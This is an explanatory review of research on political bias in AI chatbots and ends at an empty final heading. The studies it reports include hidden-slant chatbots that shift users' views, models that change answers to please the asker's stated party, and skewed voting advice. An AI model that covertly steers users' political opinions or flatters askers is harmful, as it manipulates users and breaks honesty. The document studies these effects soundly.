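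For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked American participants to rate ChatGPT's political bias after a short conversation with it. The scale ran from strong left-wing bias to strong right-wing bias, with "relatively neutral" in the middle. Most participants who had received no information about bias had no strong opinion about whether ChatGPT was biased. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party.

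The last difference, which the Exeter survey would suggest, is that CNTI's interviewees were comparing chatbots with news outlets, many of which they disliked, while the American voters rated AI by itself. A person can rate AI poorly in a poll and still prefer it to television news. In the Reuters Institute's survey, though, more people trusted news in general (37%) than news from chatbots (20%), so some interviewees' preference for chatbots is unusual.

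### Chatbots with a hidden slant

People who express distrust in a poll may or may not stay wary when they use a slanted chatbot. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people talk to one without being told about the slant. (Fisher also led the later paper arguing that political neutrality is impossible.) The researchers randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to one of three versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, and the third was a neutral control.

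In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, discussed them with the chatbot, and gave their opinions again. The topics included covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave, and the Lacey Act of 1900, an American wildlife law. Most people treated the chatbot as a reference work. About 81% of first questions had the form "What is X?", and only about 6% of participants asked for its opinion.

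The slant still influenced people's views. On topics that liberals usually support, people who used the conservative chatbot had about four times the odds of a larger shift to the right, compared with people who used the neutral one. This was true of both Democrats and Republicans. The liberal chatbot had no additional effect on these topics, apparently because the neutral version had already moved both parties to the left. The neutral version had declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a standard political test, so a chatbot that refuses to take sides may still shift people's opinions.

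In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They submitted a budget, got the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and then submitted a final version. The largest average changes came when people talked to a chatbot from the other side:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
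| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

In each case, participants moved about 8.4% of the whole budget from their own party's priorities to the other party's, after conversations averaging five messages. These are large effects, but it is easy to change one's mind about an imaginary city's budget. Fisher and colleagues also measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the changes may not have lasted.

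The chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques whatever their slant, but the conservative version emphasized security and veterans' sacrifices more, while the liberal version put more emphasis on fairness. A reader looking for a pushy tone or false statements could easily have missed the slant.

About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot noticed the bias, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing reduced its influence. This doesn't prove that awareness is useless, because the researchers didn't randomly assign who would notice. People may have noticed the bias because their chatbot's answers were strongly slanted, which would hide any protective effect. A modest benefit would also have been hard to detect, since only about a hundred people noticed. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were influenced somewhat less in a few of the comparisons,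 but the same problems apply to that result.

Other research suggests that AI systems' ordinary leanings can also influence people. Before the 2024 American election, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, had voters discuss politics with language models that favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Among neutral voters, how strongly the answers leaned towards Biden correlated with how far those voters shifted. In the experiments reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who worked repeatedly with biased AI systems became more biased themselves.

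### History written by GPT-4o

A model's framing can influence readers even when nobody has instructed it to be partisan. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Each person read either Wikipedia summaries or one of three versions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote the default version in the role of "historian and teacher", and the other two had a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate.

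Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the averages were:

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

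The default summaries therefore had about half the effect of deliberately liberal ones. Both effects are small. A randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a move from a moderate position towards a somewhat liberal one, which somewhat overstates a change of a tenth of a point. The change also wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately.

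The experiment used Wikipedia as its baseline, but Wikipedia has its own editors and framing, so the results show how much GPT-4o's text differed from Wikipedia's, not how far it was from neutral. The same results could also mean that Wikipedia is too conservative, though few of its critics say so.

Still, a small effect from one short reading could matter if millions of people learn history this way. The default summaries are also closer to everyday use than the slanted chatbots, since most people don't ask for a partisan account. It is less certain whether the effect extends beyond two episodes of left-wing protest, although GPT-4o also tended towards liberal framing when the researchers had it summarise other events, including anti-union protests.

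### Warning people first

If people are persuaded partly because they take a chatbot to be neutral, telling them it isn't should make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this in their main experiment. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each agreed with at least one claim that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these claims for three rounds with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

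Before the conversation, participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group saw nothing. Another read a general notice that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to make them balanced. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so Republicans were told about liberal material and Democrats about conservative material. The fourth read the same warning along with facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

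With no warning, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and lowered the share of people who completely reversed their position from 34.4% to 22.1%.

Even a warning with a photograph left nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect intact. The warned participants still paid attention, and those who got the longer warning wrote and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people look for ways to defend the view their side holds.

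Such warnings also make good arguments less persuasive. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists here, and participants who heard that it favoured the other party learned less from it. The researchers described the same model to one party as left-leaning and to the other as right-leaning, using selected true facts about Altman for both. An opponent of a well-supported finding could use the same method with little need to lie.

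### Does seeming neutral make an answer more persuasive?

DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that chatbots may persuade people partly because they seem neutral. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because a chatbot that favours the other party is both biased and hostile. The 28% effect might come from the loss of perceived neutrality or from people seeing the chatbot as an opponent.

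The general notice came closer to separating doubt about neutrality from hostility. It warned people that the chatbot might be biased, without saying in which direction, and had no detectable effect on persuasion. This may mean that only hostility reduced persuasion, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of up to about 17% of the normal effect. The notice also mentioned the developers' efforts to produce balanced answers, which may have reassured people as much as the warning worried them. The German disclaimer, which was equally unspecific, also had little effect on trust.

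A better test would add a group who are told that the chatbot favours their own party. If the chatbot persuades people because they think it is neutral, that warning should weaken its influence too. If people only resist opponents, the warning should leave its influence unchanged or even increase it. The researchers would also need to keep the chatbot's replies the same for every group, since people who argue more get different replies.

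The other experiments can't settle the question because they varied something else. Fisher and colleagues changed the chatbot's slant but told every participant that they would be talking to an AI language model. Shu and colleagues changed the text. Both experiments show that slanted content influences people, but the same content might have had as much influence under a columnist's name. An earlier study by Goel and colleagues measured beliefs about neutrality but, as DiGiuseppe and Robison point out, didn't vary them. People who consider AI neutral may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

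Some evidence suggests that the machine heuristic doesn't play a large role. Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that conversations with language models reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human. People therefore didn't need to believe that a machine wrote the arguments to be persuaded, though that belief might still add to the effect.

Apparent neutrality could also matter indirectly, by keeping people from arguing. Participants pushed back when they heard that ChatGPT favoured the other party, but a user who didn't notice the slant would have no reason to. In the experiment with slanted chatbots, 46% of the people exposed to one didn't think it was biased.

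## How people rate answers when they do not know the source

People talking to a single chatbot can't compare its answers with any others, which may help explain why so many missed a slant that researchers had deliberately added. Showing people answers from many models makes a slant easier to see. Hiding the models' names makes the ratings fairer, because a dislike of Elon Musk or Sam Altman can't affect them. Two large American studies worked this way. One asked people which party an answer favoured and the other asked whether they approved of the answer, and the results don't entirely agree.

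### Which party does this answer favour?

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, they removed the models' names and asked Americans to compare pairs of answers. The 10,007 participants made 18 judgements each, for a total of 180,126.

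Comparing answers is useful because people differ in how readily they call anything biased, and someone who suspects every answer can still tell which of two leans further. But comparisons only rank the models. They can't show whether any model is neutral, since the least slanted of 24 left-wing models would still be left-wing. As Hall explains in his essay *AI’s Political Architecture*, the researchers also asked readers whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, then averaged the replies into a score for each model. A score of zero means that readers saw no slant overall.

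*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reported that readers saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. This agreement is the most informative result in the study, because Democrats have no obvious motive to complain of a left-wing slant. If only Republicans had seen it, the scores might have reflected their suspicions rather than the answers.

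One question was whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolition on the ground that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder, and readers saw it as left-leaning. They scored an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning. People who agree on all the facts about executions could still give any of these answers, because they disagree about which values matter most.

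OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. The ratio is that large partly because Google's average, like DeepSeek's, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. xAI, Musk's company, advertises its models as unbiased, but they had the second-largest slant. When the researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025, readers rated xAI's Grok the most left-leaning. Gemini was the only one without a noticeable left-wing slant. Democrats saw such a slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives ratings by party.

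These scores are out of date, because the order at the top changed within months and the companies have since released several generations of newer models. Surveys of this size are too expensive to run for every release, and Hall reports that models can't yet replace human readers because their judgements of slant often differ from people's.

### Telling a model to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried to reduce the slant by simply instructing the models to take a neutral stance. Readers saw less slant in the resulting answers and rated them as better. They also said they were more likely to trust them and to consider using the model. Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who had seen the most slant to begin with.

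Harrison notes that the instruction made the models' answers more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". Readers may have found the neutral answers less slanted because they represented both sides better, or because cautious wording sounds neutral. A model could call an issue complex, make only one side's case, and still seem less slanted because of the wording. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who compared some of these slant scores with their own measure of coverage, warn that a model can seem neutral by giving one generic, centrist answer that leaves out minority views.

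Hall concludes that Americans prefer neutral answers to ones that echo their politics. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when readers had scored them as unslanted. But readers supplied both the quality and slant ratings, and people who like an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted. A better test would have the researchers decide which answers are one-sided.

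### Maximum equal approval

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, ran a study that allows this test. They used a different definition of neutrality, which they call maximum equal approval. A neutral answer wins as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides of an issue while keeping the two sides' approval equal. An earlier version of this definition appeared in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), which presented it as a numerical form of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

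Suppose that a user asks question $x$ and a model gives answer $y$. Let $s_1(x,y)$ be the average approval of people on one side of the issue and $s_2(x,y)$ the average approval of people on the other, both between 0 and 1. The most neutral answer is then

$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|$$

where $\mathcal{P}(x)$ is the Pareto frontier. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer wins more approval from one side without losing approval from the other. The formula therefore works in two steps: discard every answer that isn't on the frontier, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the sides.

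Here is how it works with three invented answers:

| Answer | Approval on side 1 | Approval on side 2 | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | No, because both sides prefer B |

Both sides rate answer C equally, but both rate B higher, so the first step removes C. Of the remaining two, B has the smaller gap between the sides' ratings, so B is selected. Without the first step, C would be selected, and an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

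The frontier depends on which answers the researchers test. If someone wrote an answer D that scored 0.70 and 0.69, it would push B off the frontier. Stray and colleagues argue that because a model could word an answer in endless ways, the frontier should in theory meet the line of equal approval at exactly one point. They compared only eight kinds of answer, so the "most neutral" answer in their results is the best of those eight. They also measured imbalance in two other ways, by the ratio between the two sides' approval and by the approval of the less satisfied side, and got nearly the same results.

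Stray and colleagues defend this definition on practical grounds. They draw on research on conflict mediation, where mediators stay neutral to keep both sides' trust. They would rather have some AI systems that everyone trusts than a separate system for each political camp. They rejected defining a neutral chatbot as one that never changes anyone's mind, because such a chatbot would have to hide the facts that users would find most persuasive.

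One weakness of this definition is that a side gains by being hard to please. If people on one side distrust AI and mark every answer down by 0.10, the answer that both sides approve of equally will lean their way. Stray and colleagues knew that distrust could skew the balance, though their averages show little sign that it did.

They also discuss a criticism associated with the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality. They reply that equal approval helps many groups with little power, because it gives a small group as much weight as a large one. They add that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. However, equal approval doesn't help a group that is large but weak, because it gives the group less weight than its numbers would.

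### What 7,434 people approved of

Stray and colleagues chose 20 American issues that are mainly about values. For each issue, they used a standard survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal, to sort people into two sides. This avoids assuming that everyone is simply liberal or conservative. Each participant gave a position on four issues, and most held a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

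The researchers took ten questions per issue, nearly all from Reddit posts. Some were neutral ("What are your opinions on gun control?") and others were loaded ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?"). Five models gave their default answers to each question: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a paragraph of the same length and took no position. The researchers kept each of the 1,600 answers to about 150 words, removed the formatting and named the dataset PARETO.

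Each participant read four answers on different issues without knowing which model had written them. They said how far they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counted as 0, disagreement as 0.25, a neutral reply as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average reply was closer to "agree" than to "neither agree nor disagree", not that 68% of people approved.

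| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it was most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
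| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

Liberals rated the default answers of GPT, Llama, Gemini and Claude higher than conservatives did, and the gap was largest for GPT. Grok's answers had almost no gap because liberals rated them lower than the other models' answers. Conservatives gave Grok the same score as GPT and a lower score than Claude or Gemini. Grok's answers resemble answer C in the invented example, and they reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues.

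This result is very different from the one in 2025, when readers rated Grok the most left-leaning model. xAI may have moved Grok to the right, but the difference could also come from the method, because Stray and colleagues tested different questions and asked about approval rather than partisan slant.

The clearest evidence of how balance affects approval comes from GPT-5.4, because it wrote both a default and a balanced answer to every question. Conservatives' approval was 0.08 higher for the balanced answers than for the default ones, while liberals' was 0.03 lower. The average gap between the two groups fell from 0.12 to 0.01.

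Conservatives and liberals also approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers that argued their own side. Conservatives scored the balanced answers at 0.68 and the answers on their own side at 0.74. Liberals scored them at 0.69 and 0.75, so both groups' approval was about 8% lower for balanced answers. Stray and colleagues take this as a sign that even partisan users might accept a balanced chatbot.

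These figures complicate Hall's conclusion that people prefer neutral answers. Here the researchers decided which answers were one-sided, and people slightly preferred the ones that took their side. A company competing for users might be tempted to cater to even a small preference.

The ratings of fairness are more troubling, because people considered an answer arguing only their side to be about as fair as one that argued both. When they read the balanced answer instead of the one-sided one, their agreement that the answer was fair fell by 2% at most. Stray and colleagues treat this as further evidence that answers can be balanced with little loss of approval. But readers seem to be poor judges of one-sidedness when it favours them, so maximum equal approval depends on the other side's ratings to detect it.

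### Where balance worked and where it failed

Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers (public money for private school fees) and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both. Agreement was harder to reach on abortion and healthcare.

On average, people approved of balanced answers only slightly less than of answers that argued their side, but the gap was large on some issues. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer on abortion, and liberals' was 14% lower on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to people who objected to any mention of the other side's case. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

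The balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight answers on 12 of the 20 issues. On the other eight, a default answer from GPT, Gemini or Claude was more neutral, so giving each side a paragraph of equal length doesn't guarantee equal approval.

The models' default answers didn't always lean liberal either. On school vouchers and hate speech, most were more popular with conservatives. Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, but pleased conservatives more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Its average gap is therefore nearly zero partly because opposite leanings cancel out.

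Hate speech also shows why a gap in approval isn't necessarily a bias. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly ruled that the First Amendment protects it, and Stray and colleagues classed protecting it as the conservative position. A model that states the law correctly may therefore please conservatives more.

The figures for single issues are less precise than the overall averages. Participants rated 29,736 answers in total, or about 186 for each kind of answer on each issue, and those are split between two sides. A gap of a few hundredths on one issue could easily be due to chance.

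Answers to loaded questions also received significantly less approval than answers to neutral ones, and the drop was largest for the models' default answers. A model that answers neutral survey questions well may do worse on questions phrased the way people talk about politics online.

### What readers complained about

Participants rarely disliked an answer strongly. They gave an average score of 0.25 or less across the seven statements to 14% of one-sided answers, 7% of default answers and 4% of balanced ones. They also explained in their own words what they liked and disliked. Stray and colleagues used an OpenAI model to sort these comments into categories, so the percentages that follow are approximate.

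Among people who disliked a default answer, 49% complained that it was one-sided, 43% that it oversimplified the issue, and 26% that it ignored the user's perspective. One reader noticed that Claude had called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend" in an answer about birthright citizenship. Others found a cost-benefit approach to moral questions dehumanising.

Of the people who disliked a balanced answer, 45% also called it one-sided. They made up less than 2% of everyone who rated a balanced answer, since only 4% disliked one. Stray and colleagues had expected something like this because of the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people with strong opinions to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Some of the complaints may have been justified, since one model had chosen the arguments for both sides, and two paragraphs of the same length can differ in how convincing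 they are.

Among people who disliked a balanced answer, 20% found it unclear or incoherent, twice the share for default answers, and 10% said it gave a false balance. A user who wants a short, clear answer may not want two competing arguments compressed into 150 words.

Not everyone wanted neutrality, so no single style would have satisfied everyone. Among people who liked a default answer, 20% praised it for taking a reasoned position, and one person liked Grok's answer on gun control because it stated a position immediately. Among those who liked a balanced answer, 66% praised it for presenting both sides.

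### Approval in America, and accuracy

Both studies measured the perceptions of Americans. An answer on healthcare that seems balanced to Americans might seem right-wing to readers in countries where politicians argue about how to run a public system rather than whether to have one. Stray and colleagues designed their method to work in other countries, with local issues and local sides, but they tested it only in the United States. Their participants were younger than the population and mostly women. The researchers recruited slightly more conservatives than liberals, but this matters less than it would in an opinion poll because they calculated each side's approval separately.

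The participants also rated short answers to other people's questions. Someone who wants to know whether their neighbour can be deported may judge an answer differently from a paid participant who only imagines asking. Real users can reply, and a model that starts out balanced may become less so as the conversation continues.

Both teams acknowledge that approval does not measure accuracy. Stray and colleagues hope that equal approval will still push models towards the truth, because people will object to misleading arguments for the other side. That seems plausible for errors that opponents recognise, but equal approval wouldn't catch a false statement that nobody realises is false, or one that both sides like. Stray and colleagues leave the question to future research, and chose issues where values matter more than facts.

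Accurate answers could even get worse ratings. Hall told Harrison that readers might perceive a plain factual tone as biased, and he thinks some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions of slant. In *AI's Political Architecture* he recalls an embarrassment for Google in February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's memes had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and left the decision to the user, an answer that readers would presumably not see as favouring a party.

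The ratings also don't show where a slant comes from. Readers saw most models as leaning the same way, which could be because the models share web text in their training data, because companies use similar raters, or because they train on one another's output. The success of the neutrality prompt doesn't identify the cause, because an instruction can offset a slant whatever its origin.

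## What audits of chatbots find, and why they disagree

In June 2026 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's model had given the most skewed political answers in its test, with 80% presenting only left-leaning arguments. A few weeks later, a Swedish-led team had six models write about Swedish politics, and OpenAI's wrote the most balanced texts. Both were audits, in which an auditor gives a model set questions or tasks and scores the answers. An audit can detect a slant that readers miss, but the result depends on what the auditor asks, how they score the answers and even who they appear to be.

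### Thirty words per answer

Schaul (2026) tested chatbots for the Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, using the questions that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had written for their study of perceived slant. Each model had to answer in at most 30 words. A reporter then marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 57% and gave only left-leaning positions in the other 43%, according to The Decoder. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

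The 30-word limit probably exaggerated the differences. A model that would devote 60% of a long answer to one side may have room for only that side in a short one, and would then count as completely one-sided. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context. But Gemini fit both sides within the limit, so the limit can't fully explain the differences.

OpenAI and Google both said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the Post asked each model each question five times and found the results fairly stable. A more likely explanation is that the Post used an API, a connection for programmers, and supplied its own instructions, while the ChatGPT app uses OpenAI's instructions.

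The scoring also treats a two-sided answer as neutral, whatever the question. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini gave arguments for and against. No other model argued for conquest. Gemini's answer is more neutral by the Post's measure, though plenty of people would prefer the others.

### Questionnaires

The oldest kind of audit uses quizzes that place people on a political map. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and four answers ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Törnberg and Schimmel gave it to six models in April 2026 for *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. On a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), all six scored left of center, from −0.42 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1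 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The test's imbalance makes this result more convincing. Törnberg and Schimmel classed 36 of the 62 statements as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and six as not political. A model that always chose "agree" would score (36 − 20)/62, or about 0.26, slightly to the right. Models, like people, tend to agree with statements, so their scores may understate how far left their answers are.

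Questionnaires are cheap and anyone can repeat them, but they don't resemble ordinary use, because few people ask a chatbot to choose one of four options.

### Writing tasks in Sweden

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested models in a way closer to everyday use. They took 97 policy issues from Sweden's online voting guides, added ten of their own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a blog post or a policy brief. They wrote three versions of each combination, one with an instruction to explain why the proposal was a good idea, one with an instruction to explain why it was a bad idea, and one with neither. That made 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or 148,302 in total.

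Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the texts on a scale from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against). In the version without a "good" or "bad" instruction, most of the OpenAI model's texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 issues, compared with only nine issues for Grok.

Grok also differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, it wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and refused three times. Its average without the refusals was −0.46 ((22 + 1 − 17 − 40)/74). The other five models averaged +0.83.

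Chalmers University of Technology's announcement, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents this as reassuring. But the results for the other five models more likely reflect a tendency to agree with whatever is proposed than moderation. Those models supported a third legal gender, but they also supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, with an average of +0.79. These proposals come from opposite sides of the same debate, so a model that argues for both is probably following the wording of the request.

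The supposedly neutral prompts encouraged this. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a request for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an argument for one side. With these prompts, no model wrote mostly against any of the proposals. The proposals included both left-wing and right-wing ones, so a model that argued for every proposal would end up near the middle of Swedish politics even if none of its texts were balanced.

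The comparison with political parties has a different problem. The researchers measured the average distance between each model's score and each party's position, and all six models came closest to the centre-left Social Democrats. But the voting guides recorded every party as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A perfectly neutral model would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. The closest party would be the one that most often chose "agree" over "completely agree", whatever its politics. The differences in distance also weren't statistically significant, and the researchers hadn't finished checking the automatic sorting against human judgement.

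Part of the disagreement with American audits is real, though, because whether a model counts as left or right of centre depends on which country's centre is used. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar test in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and they suggest that Sweden's politics are generally further left.

### Voting advice in Denmark

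Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote wants a party that fits their own opinions, not the chatbot's, so testing its voting advice is rather different from testing its opinions. The University of Copenhagen's *Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes how researchers led by Stephanie Brandl ran both kinds of test on models including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

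The researchers first had the models answer a questionnaire for Danish election candidates, and the answers placed every model at the centre or to its left. They then created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models to recommend a party to each. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

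The favoured parties don't fit the questionnaire result. The Red–Green Alliance is on the far left, the Moderates are in the centre, and Liberal Alliance is a free-market party on the right. A general lean to the left would not produce that list. These parties may have clearer profiles in the models' training text, which is mostly in English, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

Recommending some parties more often than others isn't necessarily wrong, since voters also favor some parties over others. Never ranking a party first is harder to excuse if that party's own candidates supplied some of the answers. This error matters more to a voter than the model's position on a political map, and a questionnaire would not have found it.

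### Telling a model who is asking

Most audits send questions to a model without saying who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether this affects the results by asking the same questions with different introductions. They used the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew political quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew surveys for which they had answers from real Democrats and Republicans. They collected 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

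For the survey questions, they measured how far each model's answer was from each party's answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how much of one set of answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. If 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans answer yes to a question, a model that answers yes is 0.3 away from the Democrats and 0.6 away from the Republicans, so its answer counts as closer to the Democrats.

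Without an introduction, the models were closer to the Democrats on 57–63% of all the survey questions and on 70–77% of the 500 that divided the parties most. The researchers then introduced each of those 500 questions with either "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or a version in which the asker was a progressive Democrat.

| Who the asker claims to be | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) | Replies naming the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted (average) |
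|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative introduction reduced the share of Democratic-leaning answers by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to the Republicans on most questions. The progressive introduction raised it by only 10 to 17 points. Measured by distance, the average shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left (0.081 versus 0.010).

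Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to sycophancy. On their account, a model treats a bare multiple-choice question as coming from a researcher who wants a liberal answer, and gives one, so telling it that the asker is a progressive changes little. In a follow-up with the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, and the last column of the table shows the results. They also had the models describe the likely asker, and 94% of the 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure.

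The experiment leaves little doubt that a stated identity changes the answers. This happened in every model, and again when the researchers repeated the main questions and when they set the temperature to zero. It is much less certain that the usual left lean comes from an imagined liberal researcher.

A ceiling effect could account for most of the asymmetry. A model that is already closer to the Democrats on about 74% of questions can move at most 26 points further toward them, but up to 74 points away. Using the midpoint of each range, the progressive introduction moved the models about half of the possible distance and the conservative one about 60%, so the proportional shifts were fairly similar.

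Törnberg and Schimmel discuss this possibility and report that their data fit it. Models that leaned further left at the start moved further right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and less far left for the progressive one (−0.79). They use these correlations to argue against the idea that training made the models resist conservative users, which seems reasonable. But a model that leaned left because of its training and also tended to please users would show the same pattern, so the correlations don't show whether the initial lean came from training or from an attempt to please the auditor.

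Six models are also very few. A correlation of 0.80 from six cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.98, and two of the six models come from OpenAI. Some correlation would appear in any case, because a model that starts further left has further to move. The "eight times" figure also depends on the method. The rightward shift was about three times the leftward one when counted in questions rather than distance. When the researchers averaged four runs, the leftward shift in distance disappeared, so the ratio could not be calculated.

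A smaller test in the same paper provides the best evidence against the idea that the models answer as if a liberal researcher were asking. On the 30 most partisan questions, the conservative introduction moved answers 0.47 away from the Democrats. Introducing the asker as "an ordinary American" moved them by 0.035, and as a retiree by 0.032. If the models' usual answers were mainly meant to please a left-wing academic, replacing the academic with a retiree should have made much more difference. The typical asker in the models' descriptions was also very close to the political center, at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

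The 75% in the table may have a simpler explanation: a model tends to name the answer it would give anyway. The wording "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is also somewhat ambiguous, since a model could treat it as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Sycophancy probably still contributes, because the answers also shifted, though less, when the asker claimed only to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

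The left lean in ordinary audits is real, but it doesn't predict what a chatbot will tell a user whose politics are known. Törnberg and Schimmel sensibly recommend that auditors vary who is asking and report both results.

### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

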